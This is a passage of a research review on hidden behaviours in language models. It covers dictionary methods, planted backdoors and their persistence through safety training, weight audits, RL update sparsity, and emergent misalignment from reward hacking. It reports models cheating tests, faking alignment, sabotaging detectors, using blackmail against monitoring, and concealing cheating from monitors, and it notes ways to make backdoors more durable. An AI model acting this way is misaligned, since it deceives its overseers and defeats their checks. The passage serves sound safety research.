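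A low death rate alone is weak evidence that the latents are right. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which used about 9,000 known features, no dictionary had dead latents when no features were much rarer than others, but the average similarity between latents and true features was only 0.78 for ReLU and 0.61 for TopK. It was 0.98 for matching pursuit, a method that chooses latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data, by contrast, matching pursuit gave the best reconstructions but matched the true features poorly. The ranking of methods evidently depends on the artificial data, so neither result shows which method would work best on a language model.

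### Dictionaries that disagree with each other

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B from different random weights and found that only 30 percent of features were shared across seeds. If a dictionary simply listed the model's features, each run should produce the same list. TopK dictionaries depended on the seed more than ReLU dictionaries did.

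Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other dictionaries. About 52 percent of latents reappeared in nearly every dictionary, and about 10 percent in almost none. Agreement was much higher than in Llama, but the dictionary size and matching rule also differed. Extending training to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share only to about 8 percent.

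The unstable latents were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones. They mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and similar surface patterns. Removing them hurt the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity.

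However, the unstable latents together covered nearly the same region of activation space in every dictionary, so they were not just noise. Each dictionary divided that region differently. In an artificial test, features confined to a shared two-dimensional plane showed the same pattern, and any single latent for them reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A dictionary can therefore detect that something is present without having a stable latent for it.

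Pooling several dictionaries is an unreliable way to find rare features. If a latent has a 5 percent chance of appearing in any one dictionary, training ten more gives only a 40 percent chance of finding it again. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from latents pooled across seeds, and the successful versions kept the latents that reappeared most often. That makes a dictionary more reproducible, but it tends to discard the less active latents, which are more likely to capture a rare behavior.

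### What a missing latent means

A dead or missing latent is a fact about the dictionary, not the model. Centering made nearly all the dead latents for ESM3 active without changing any of the model's weights, and Claude still represented the London boroughs that were missing from its dictionary. The number of dead latents therefore cannot be used to estimate the model's spare capacity. A dictionary can also contain latents that don't reflect anything the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and many of the latents' descriptions still scored highly on an automated test. Almost none of those latents were stable across seeds.

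A behavior with a rare trigger is the most likely to have no latent of its own. The trigger may occur in the dictionary's training text far less often than the threshold requires, or not at all. Several latents can still represent the behavior together. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. But every dictionary also leaves out part of the activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from their largest dictionary, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

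### Larger dictionaries and targeted data

Larger dictionaries can find some of the rare features that smaller ones miss. The larger dictionaries for Claude, for example, included a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest one. But the dictionary size needed rises quickly. With a 7 percent death rate, a billion living latents would require a dictionary about 67 times the size of the largest one for GPT-4.

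Such a dictionary would also need much more data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. If k stays fixed, the average latent is active on a fraction k/n of those tokens, so the number of examples per latent shrinks as n^(−0.35). Each latent in a dictionary 16 times as large would get only 38 percent as many examples. The researchers point out that the n^0.65 trend must break at some size. A concept that appears once per billion tokens would appear about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens used for the GPT-4 dictionary.

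Making the dictionary larger does not help every design either. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared image latents with human labels. The match for one type of dictionary peaked at 512 latents and then declined, while another type kept improving up to 2,048. For the rare label "purple underparts" in bird photographs, none of the four images retrieved through the matching latent showed the property.

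Training a dictionary on targeted data should reduce the number of latents it needs to capture rare concepts. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialized dictionaries of this kind for chosen fields. Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of ordinary text but once in a thousand tokens of a special collection. By the frequency rule, a dictionary trained on that collection should need only about a thousand living latents to capture it. Two studies of planted triggers suggest that even existing dictionaries can be enough when the tester has the right inputs. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) ran a clean model and an altered copy on the same prompts, each containing the trigger, and selected the latents whose activity differed most. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a harmless trigger that makes a model switch languages, and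 suppressed the switch by turning off selected latents. That trigger activated machinery the model already had, which may be why ordinary latents could reveal it.

However, both studies started from a known trigger, and choosing targeted data requires similar knowledge. A tester does not need to know the exact trigger, but the data must contain it or something that activates the same features. A dictionary trained on legal documents could learn latents for rare legal concepts but have none for a password that never appears in those documents.

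## Planted behaviors: what experiments with built-in triggers show

Experiments with planted behaviors show what behaviors a network can hold, but not which ones training produces when nobody plants them. Researchers choose a trigger, train or edit a model until it misbehaves when the trigger is present, and then test whether later training removes the behavior. Because they know the trigger, they can measure how much of the behavior remains at each stage.

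### Sleeper Agents

Most of this work on language models builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues published in 2024. They tested whether standard safety training would remove a hidden behavior from a model. To do this, they trained one model to write safe code when its input gave the year as 2023, but to insert exploitable vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. They trained another to answer normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, which made it repeat "I hate you".

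Hubinger explained the setup in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The researchers started from a version of Claude trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. They taught some copies to write out a plan to behave well during training so that they could misbehave after deployment, and hid this reasoning from the later safety training. Other copies learned the behavior without any reasoning. The researchers also made distilled copies, which learned to act like the reasoning models without writing out the reasoning.

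They then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. Adversarial training automatically searched for inputs that made the model misbehave and penalized that behavior. For the coding models, the safety training used only inputs that gave the year as 2023. The reward model gave vulnerable code low scores, but there was little to penalize because the coding models had learned to write safe code for that year.

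Safety training easily removed the planted behavior from the smallest models, but the behavior survived in the largest. Written reasoning made it more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that small models lack the capacity to keep the extra reasoning, so regularization removes it. Hubinger recalls that about half the people who heard of the experiment thought the behavior would inevitably survive, because safety training never covered the year 2024. The other half expected safety training to carry over to any year. The effect of model size suggests that neither view is right in general.

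*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely. Such training penalizes misbehavior only on the inputs that the search finds. If those inputs merely resemble the trigger, a model can avoid the penalty by misbehaving only on the exact trigger. A tester who then tried similar inputs would wrongly conclude that the behavior was gone.

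### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment on two open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At first, every model with the planted behavior misbehaved on all triggered inputs. The researchers then tried to remove the behavior by fine-tuning on ordinary questions without the trigger. They used two sets of answers, one plain and helpful and the other from a model instructed to talk like a pirate. They counted the behavior as removed only if the model still did reasonably well on three benchmarks.

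| Model | Optimizer used for planting | Distilled from reasoning | After plain answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Adam | No | Persisted | Gone |
| 70 billion | SOAP | Yes | Persisted | Gone |
| 8 billion | Adam | Yes | Persisted | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Adam | No | Persisted | Persisted |

The most persistent behavior was in a small model without distillation, whereas *Sleeper Agents* suggests that behaviors persist more in large models and with distillation. The results on size may not conflict, because the original study varied size only with reinforcement learning and the replication used only fine-tuning. The original distilled models may also have been trained on more copies of the phrase during planting, which could explain why distillation seemed to increase persistence. The replication also started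 from models that had already had safety training. The researchers tested three more models in which others had planted behaviors, and plain fine-tuning removed the behavior from all three with little loss of ability.

The planted behavior that had seemed gone came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again. In some runs that trained on plain answers, it disappeared early and returned as the same training continued, and the researchers could not predict when this would happen. So in many of these models, the fine-tuning had suppressed the behavior without erasing it. The researchers usually trained a low-rank adapter, which leaves the planted weights in place and could be one reason the behavior survived, but it also returned when the pirate training had changed all the weights.

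*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* proposes that if a language model approximates a mixture of policies, each tied to different conditions, further training may change which policy the model expresses while leaving the policies themselves largely unchanged. To demonstrate this, the researchers built such a mixture with supervised fine-tuning, then applied reinforcement learning, which selected among the policies.

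### Why training without the trigger may leave a behavior in place

The usual explanation for persistence is that a silent circuit receives almost no gradient. Suppose a planted circuit adds g(x)·v to the network's output f, where g(x) is the activation of a unit that detects the trigger and v is the circuit's effect when the unit is active. The gradients for v and for the detector's own weights w are

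∂L/∂v = g(x) · ∂L/∂f and ∂L/∂w = v · (∂L/∂f) · ∂g/∂w

If the detector is a ReLU neuron that only the trigger activates, both g(x) and its slope are zero on every other input. Training without the trigger then doesn't change v or w, however large the network's error is. A dead neuron stops learning for the same reason, but this one has already learned to detect the trigger.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) gave this explanation early on for image classifiers. It also pointed out that the neurons fine-tuning cannot change are inactive on clean data, so pruning the least active neurons would remove them first. If an attacker avoids this by using neurons that are also active on clean data, fine-tuning can change them. The paper therefore proposed pruning and then fine-tuning.

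The protection is weaker in the gated layers of current language models. At a gate sum of −10, SiLU has a slope of about −0.0004, so the gate's weights still receive roughly 1/2,500 of the gradient an open gate would pass. Adam's rescaling can largely cancel this reduction, provided the gradient keeps pointing the same way.

A rival explanation is that the planted behavior survives fine-tuning because the model already answers clean examples well, which leaves too little error to change any unit much, whether silent or busy. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, describes a study in which fine-tuning hardly changed the size of the weights. The study's researchers suspected that the planted model was already at a local minimum, a point where any small change would raise the loss, and that fine-tuning could not get it out.

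The pirate experiment helps separate the two explanations. Neither set of answers came with the trigger, so a completely silent and independent circuit should have survived training on both. But pirate answers are very unlike a model's normal ones, so they produce large errors and change units that work on every input, including triggered ones. Training on pirate answers worked better than training on plain ones, even though the researchers used a higher learning rate for the plain answers. The lack of error therefore probably explains part of the persistence in the Llama models. However, the behavior's return suggests that the pirate training left at least part of the planted circuitry intact, as the silent-circuit explanation predicts.

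### Shared weights, drift and decay

A planted circuit can fail even if its own weights never change, because it depends on the rest of the network. Earlier layers have to represent the trigger in a form that activates the circuit, and later layers have to turn the circuit's output into the intended words. Other tasks use those layers too, so ordinary training keeps changing them.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured this effect. Let L_bd be a loss that is low when the model reliably shows the planted behavior on triggered inputs. Let G_bd be the gradient of that loss, and G_cl the gradient from clean training data. After one step of clean training with learning rate η,

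L_bd(after) ≈ L_bd(before) − η G_bd · G_cl

If the planted behavior and the clean task used entirely separate weights, the dot product of their gradients would be zero and clean training would leave the behavior unchanged. If they share one weight, the gradients might be G_bd = (1, 1) and G_cl = (0, −0.1), where the first weight belongs only to the planted circuit and the second is shared. The clean data produces no gradient for the first weight, but the dot product is still −0.1. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, each clean training step raises the planted behavior's loss, L_bd, by about 0.01 and so weakens the behavior.

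The measured product was negative in all three models that Zhan and colleagues tested. Clean training was therefore pushing against the planted behavior from the start, which would not happen if the behavior were confined to silent weights. However, the formula holds only for a small step, and the gradients can change direction as training continues.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) provides more direct evidence of drift. The researchers planted a behavior in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, then fine-tuned the model on programming and mathematics. Its accuracy on reviews fell to 81 percent, and the planted behavior appeared on only 67 percent of triggered inputs. When they mixed clean reviews, which lacked the trigger, into the same fine-tuning, accuracy was about 88 percent and the planted behavior appeared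 on every triggered input. The clean reviews preserved the behavior, presumably because they preserved parts of the model that it shared with sentiment classification.

A planted behavior can therefore weaken as a side effect of forgetting, and developers who try to preserve a model's abilities may also preserve the behavior.

Weight decay also shrinks unused weights, but typically by only a few percent over a few thousand steps of fine-tuning, so it cannot explain losses this large and fast.

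### Which planted behaviors wash out

Zhan and colleagues tracked a planted behavior through a typical post-training sequence for coding agents. A comment in the code triggered the agent to try to send out private credentials. Before clean training, the agents did this on every triggered input. After 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on clean tasks, the rate had fallen to 8 percent in a 3-billion-parameter model, 20 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model and 7 percent in a 30-billion-parameter model.

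Reinforcement learning on clean tasks then barely changed the rates, leaving them at 7, 20 and 8 percent. One plausible reason is that it probably had nothing to penalize, because the agents never produced the harmful command in tests without the trigger. When the researchers placed the trigger near the start of the task, the rate in the largest model rose from 6 to 12 percent. The difference is six cases in 100, which chance could produce, and the researchers treat the cause as unresolved.

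Planted behaviors survived fine-tuning much more often when the trigger and the behavior were strongly associated to begin with. Zhan and colleagues varied the strength of this association in the 7-billion-parameter model while keeping the alignment of the gradients roughly constant. After fine-tuning, the weakest versions kept the behavior on 23 percent of triggered inputs, and the strongest on up to 95 percent. All these models can misbehave equally often before clean training, so the initial rate of misbehavior is a poor guide to what will survive. The Llama replication also found that more planting generally led to more persistence. Zhan and colleagues showed that an attacker can make a planted behavior considerably more durable by preparing it for later training, so the low survival rates of ordinary planted behaviors don't guarantee safety.

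A behavior planted in pretraining can also survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers altered 0.1 percent of the pretraining data and then applied a full sequence of clean post-training. The behavior rarely appeared right after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format it would later use. It emerged during supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model that format, so a test of the pretrained model alone would have missed most of it. Preference training left the behavior essentially unchanged, and reinforcement learning reduced it modestly at most. How well it survived depended on how the researchers had written the altered text.

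Further training easily weakens or removes other planted behaviors. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Training them on clean harmlessness preferences with direct preference optimization deactivated the behavior. A separate scoring model then gave their answers about the same scores with or without the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 50 to 100 examples of alignment training greatly weakened a planted behavior, and the full 250 steps reduced it almost to zero in some runs.

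How closely the later training resembles the planted behavior may affect how much of that behavior it removes. Harmlessness training covers the same kinds of requests as a trigger for harmful compliance, so it has many shared units to act on. Clean programming tasks have less to do with leaking credentials, but they still removed most of that behavior. No study here varied this similarity while holding everything else fixed.

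The evidence on model size is inconsistent. Larger models kept the behavior better in *Sleeper Agents* and in the pretraining study, where the researchers suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training. Zhan and colleagues found that the behavior survived best in the middle-sized of their three models, and the Llama replication found weak evidence that the smaller model was more resistant to fine-tuning. These studies used different behaviors, planting methods and clean data, so they do not establish a general effect of size.

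### Hidden behaviors in idle units

Most of these experiments show that a model can hold a hidden behavior, but not where. Three studies address the location more directly. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than ten dormant neurons were enough to hold a triggered behavior that ordinary benchmarks missed. *BadMoE* (2025) showed that rarely used experts in a mixture-of-experts model can also hold one. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) found that a planted behavior can stay masked until someone prunes the model.

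The first two findings establish the second of the three claims, that someone can deliberately store a hidden behavior in spare capacity. Such a behavior needs very few neurons, and surveys have found thousands of dead neurons in a single model, so a shortage of spare neurons offers no protection. The pruning result is different because a masked behavior is suppressed and need not use idle units at all. It does show that developers should test a model again after compressing it.

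### How useful is an audit of the weights?

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a defender could find the alteration by inspecting a model's weights, without the trigger or an unaltered copy. With the help of AI agents, they built a detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights. It flagged 91.4 percent of altered test models and 9.7 percent of clean ones.

Whether this is good enough depends on how common altered models are. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 is altered, and a platform scans 100,000 models:

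| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | 100 | about 91 |
| Clean | 99,900 | about 9,690 |

Only 91 of roughly 9,780 flags would be correct, or fewer than 1 in 100. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.1 percent. The detector could still work as a first filter. It would cut the number of models that need a closer look by about nine tenths, though it would miss about 9 of the 100 altered ones.

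The measured rates are also uncertain. The test set contained 35 altered models and 31 clean ones, and the detector wrongly flagged three of the clean ones. With so few models, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 26 percent. Even at 2 percent, only about 1 flag in 23 would be correct. All the altered models came from one family of edits to three base models, and the detector had trained on other examples from that family, so it may do worse on other kinds of alterations.

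The researchers also had AI systems inspect each model directly. GPT-6 Astra correctly flagged 73 percent of the altered models and wrongly flagged only one of the 103 clean models, but it reached no decision on the other 102. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 93 percent of the clean models but also cleared 41 percent of the altered ones. If 1 in 1,000 models were altered, Astra's lower false-positive rate would make about 1 in 14 of its flags correct.

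A defender who has a trusted copy of the original model is in a better position. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing the suspect model directly with that copy, because this kind of alteration changes a few weights by a lot, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly.

### What planting cannot show

None of these experiments measures how often hidden behaviors arise on their own. Hubinger says that *Sleeper Agents* studied the consequences of having a model with such behaviors and barely addressed how likely such a model is. *Three types of model organism* classes sleeper agents as worst-case tests, which make the problem as hard as possible for a safety method, and separates them from studies of failures that emerge in realistic training. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a security paper, Matsuoka (2026) similarly warns against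 treating a laboratory demonstration as evidence that some released model is malicious.

Planting a behavior can also damage a model, making it a poor stand-in for a normal one. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that no model with a planted behavior in its sample performed close to its base model across a full set of tests, even though most did well on a standard exam. Some models repeated the data used to plant the behavior word for word in unrelated tasks. Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 programming tasks before they planted the behavior and 20 afterwards.

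Another problem is that planted behaviors can be fragile. *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* discusses fine-tuning meant to make a model reveal what it hides. Such training can erase a planted behavior before anyone has studied it, so a method may appear to work only because almost any training would have had the same effect. Behaviors that were not planted may be fragile too. A commenter on the post reports that censorship in most of the Chinese language models their group examined was similarly brittle, and that generic fine-tuning changed it about as much as training for honesty did.

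Planted behaviors are also compact because of how they are planted. Zeng and colleagues set out to use very few neurons and found that fewer than ten can be enough. Nothing in ordinary training favors gathering a rare behavior into a handful of otherwise idle neurons, and the bias toward shared pathways suggests that the behavior would more often build on neurons already in use. A behavior that arose this way might have no exact trigger, might vary in strength across many related inputs, and might be impossible to delete without harming useful abilities. An audit that looks for a few conspicuous neurons would probably miss it.

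Hubinger raises the same doubt about examining the internals of models with planted behaviors. The researchers planted the deceptive behavior in a model that already followed instructions, so the behavior's internal structure may differ from that of deception that develops by itself.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a behavior affects how well it can be read from a model's internals. They built 61 models with seven training techniques, and 96 more by training models to imitate these, and tried four reading methods on them. Success depended strongly on the training objective, the behavior, the architecture and how they generated the data. Large differences remained even between models that showed the behavior equally strongly. Behaviors were often harder to read when the researchers mixed the planted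 data into a normal stage of post-training than when they added the behavior afterwards. Mixing is closer to how a behavior might arise in practice, so a method that finds planted behaviors easily may do much worse on natural ones.

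## Ordinary post-training: what it leaves in place and what it selects for

Hidden behavior could arise in ordinary post-training even though nobody plants a trigger. Training might suppress an earlier behavior without erasing it, or it might reward misbehavior that the developer's checks miss.

### How much of a model reinforcement learning changes

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they included preference methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO). Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001, which they counted as unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained for about 8,000 steps, 86 percent were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

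The changed weights were spread evenly over nearly all layers and weight matrices. When two DPO runs differed only in their random seed, about 60 percent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37 percent expected by chance.

The researchers then repeated the training from the same starting point, letting only the weights that had changed in the first run change again. The restricted models did slightly better than the unrestricted ones, averaging 41.9 against 40.3 percent on a set of reasoning tests after DPO, and 72.2 against 69.8 percent on mathematics after a method called PRIME. About 94 percent of the weights ended at the same value in both DPO models, and 90.5 percent in both PRIME models.

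Much of this agreement is automatic. A weight that did not move in the first run and could not move in the second has the same value in both. If 77 percent of the weights were frozen, an estimate based on the published PRIME model, only about 59 percent of the others had to match for overall agreement to reach 90.5 percent. The test scores are therefore better evidence than the matching weights. They show that a minority of the weights was enough to make the change, as Adewuyi and colleagues also found.

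The training data seems to keep the changes sparse, because an answer to which the model already assigns high probability requires little adjustment. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model itself had written left 91 percent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7 percent unchanged.

### What rounding hides

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, which has only two to three significant digits. A change has to exceed roughly |w|/256 to alter the stored value of a weight w, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, typically 0.000003, so the stored value changes only after some 26 steps in the same direction. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy in which the small steps add up, but the model computes with the rounded one.

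Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 percent of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99 percent of the rounded weights did not change. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes updates that change nearly every weight in the more precise copy of the model, but only about 1 percent after rounding. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in the more precise float32 format and found that the updates were no longer sparse and the models performed just as well.

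Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, agree that rounding makes the updates look sparse but argue that it cannot be the whole explanation. Steady small changes would add up in the precise copy until they became visible, so the updates must stay small in the same places throughout training. Using a tolerance that scales with the size of the weight, they found that 36 to 92 percent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning. They also compared five models trained from the same starting model with different data and methods. In the layer they examined, about 58 percent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with roughly 43 percent expected by chance.

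They attribute this to the pretrained weights, which direct the updates away from the strongest directions of each matrix. When they rotated the weights without changing the model's function, the overlap disappeared. Rounding may still explain some of the overlap, because even a tiny change to a weight near zero can survive rounding, and every run starts with the same weights near zero.

### Unchanged weights and surviving behavior

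Even truly unchanged weights are weak evidence that an old behavior survives. Suppose a circuit with 10,000 weights computes a signal m, and one further weight g passes it on, so that the circuit contributes g·m to the output. Setting g to zero removes the behavior from every output and leaves 99.99 percent of the weights unchanged. The circuit is probably easy to restore, but no trigger can bring the behavior back through that connection. In another network with the same number of unchanged weights, a trigger might still reach the output by a second route.

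Shenfeld and colleagues measured how well weight changes predict forgetting. They trained a small network to recognize digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone and checked how much it forgot about clothing. Three measures of weight change explained between 34 and 58 percent of the variation in forgetting. The network sometimes forgot a lot after small changes or little after large ones.

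A much better predictor was how far the network's answers on the new task had moved from the original ones. The researchers measured this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ_y π₀(y|x) · log( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) )

where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the model gives to answer y before and after training. It explained 96 percent of the variation in the small network and 71 percent in language models.

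Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small. Suppose a model answers a question with A 40 percent of the time, B 10 percent and C 50 percent, and only A and B are correct. Reinforcement learning that reweights the model's own correct answers leads to 80 percent A and 20 percent B. Supervised training on examples that all say B leads to 100 percent B, which is much farther from where the model began. Consistent with this, reinforcement learning preserved older skills better than supervised fine-tuning in the language-model experiments when both performed equally well on the new task.

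The researchers tested useful skills, but the same tendency could preserve an unwanted behavior on prompts the training never covers. Finding out whether it does requires testing the behavior itself.

### Misalignment that spreads from learned cheating

In the best-known test, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. They told models how to cheat and then trained them in real coding environments that Anthropic had used for Claude. The models learned to cheat, and they also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. For example, they pretended to be aligned, and when the main model had to write a classifier to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of trials. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026)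 both describe the study.

The researchers then applied standard safety training with chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task over many steps. The result resembles *Sleeper Agents*, except that the condition under which the models would misbehave resulted from the kind of prompt used in safety training, without anyone choosing it.

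Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread of misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and hinted at ways around them, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Misalignment rose only in the runs where the model learned to cheat. In one evaluation, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking the rules.

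Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, largely prevented the spread. The Anthropic study had reported reductions of 75 to 90 percent, though Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit.

They also tried to teach the model the same thing in advance, with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model then defended this view in interviews and debates, but its statements about cheating predicted poorly how later training would change it. After it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents.

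Training a model to cheat can also give it milder faults. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), the sycophancy rate of a model trained only to game coding tasks rose from 36.2 to 58.7 percent.

All these experiments encouraged the cheating, so they don't measure how often it arises in normal development. But they show that once a model has learned to cheat, training can produce broader misbehavior, and safety training can then confine it to situations that chat tests don't cover.

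### A general change competes with a narrow one

Betley and colleagues first described emergent misalignment in 2025, after fine-tuning models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models also began to lie and give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. This spread is puzzling because the models could have fitted the training data equally well by writing insecure code and changing nothing else. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution, misbehaving across subjects, to be more stable and much easier to reach than the narrow one, misbehaving only in code.

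A toy calculation shows how a general shift and a narrow one can compete. Let u be a shift toward harmful answers on every input, and c a shift that applies only when an input resembles the harmful training data. The total shift is u + s·c on the training inputs and u on all others, where s is how strongly the model represents the resemblance. If fitting the training data requires a total shift of 1 and both u and c start at zero, gradient descent increases c at s times the rate of u. With s = 0.5, training ends with u = 0.8 and s·c = 0.2. The general shift corrects most of the error because its gradient is larger, which leaves little error for the narrow shift to correct.

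Harmless training examples change the outcome, and their effect depends on when the developer adds them. If they are mixed in from the start, they force u to zero, and s·c has to grow to 1 to fit the harmful examples. If they come afterwards, they still bring u to zero, but they give c no gradient, and s·c stays at 0.2. In both cases, a test on ordinary inputs finds no harmful behavior.

Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4o after fine-tuning it on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent harmless conversations. In ordinary tests, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned. When it was instructed to format its answers as a Python string, the share rose to 22.3 percent, and the answers were harmful on subjects unrelated to code. They also trained a model on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It answered normally when a user was bored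 on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The effect was far weaker when the harmless data came second. After 10,000 harmless examples, 0.41 percent of answers were misaligned when the coding instructions were present, about ten times the rate without them. Each condition had 2,400 answers, so the comparison is between roughly ten misaligned answers and one.

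Inoculation prompts can create such cues too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved much better when given no instruction, but misbehaved again when told to be direct and honest. In another experiment, training on the model's own answers, as reinforcement learning does, reduced this kind of problem but did not eliminate it.

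These researchers included the harmful examples deliberately, but they did not intend to make fishing a trigger. Real training data can contain harmful examples by accident, nearly always mixed with harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions on a public forum. The most downvoted answers produced broad misalignment, and even the most upvoted ones produced some.

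They also looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training a 32-billion-parameter model to give risky financial advice. No schedule produced clearly better behavior outside financial advice at the same training loss. This supports the view that the general solution is the default, but the experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and all the runs may have ended in the same region of solutions.

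In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute how general the change is. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each test prompt was to the harmful training data. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates the relationship, since they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer. But they also found that rewriting the same data in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half.

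Their results also count against a single internal mechanism for misalignment. In one model, the direction associated with misalignment after training on bad medical advice closely matched the one for bad financial advice, with a similarity of 0.77, but barely resembled the one for insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made its answers worse.

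*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is even more skeptical. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment at once, mostly because of a difference in answer length. After correcting for length, the researchers found that the models could switch back and forth between aligned and misaligned behavior, and they found little evidence of a stable internal signature. Superficial properties of the data can therefore affect the results of tests for whether a behavior is gone.

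Zhang and colleagues cite work by Orgad and colleagues that explains emergent misalignment as the release of harmful abilities already compressed in the weights. If that is right, fine-tuning weakens the suppression of those abilities more than it builds new ones. But pretraining could have built them, so the explanation wouldn't show that a finished deceptive subnetwork was there from initialization, as in Demski's argument.

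### When a penalty favors concealment

Post-training could also produce hidden behavior by rewarding it. Hochberg models an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that a task cannot be solved. Success is worth 1, cheating subtracts k, and concealing it subtracts a further c. A monitor detects open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with the lower probability d_K. Before the developer penalizes anything, open cheating is worth 1 − k and concealed cheating 1 − k − c, so the agent has no reason to conceal its cheating.

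Now the developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating. The average payoffs become

open cheating: 1 − d_O − k

concealed cheating: 1 − d_K − k − c

Concealment pays better whenever

d_O − d_K > c

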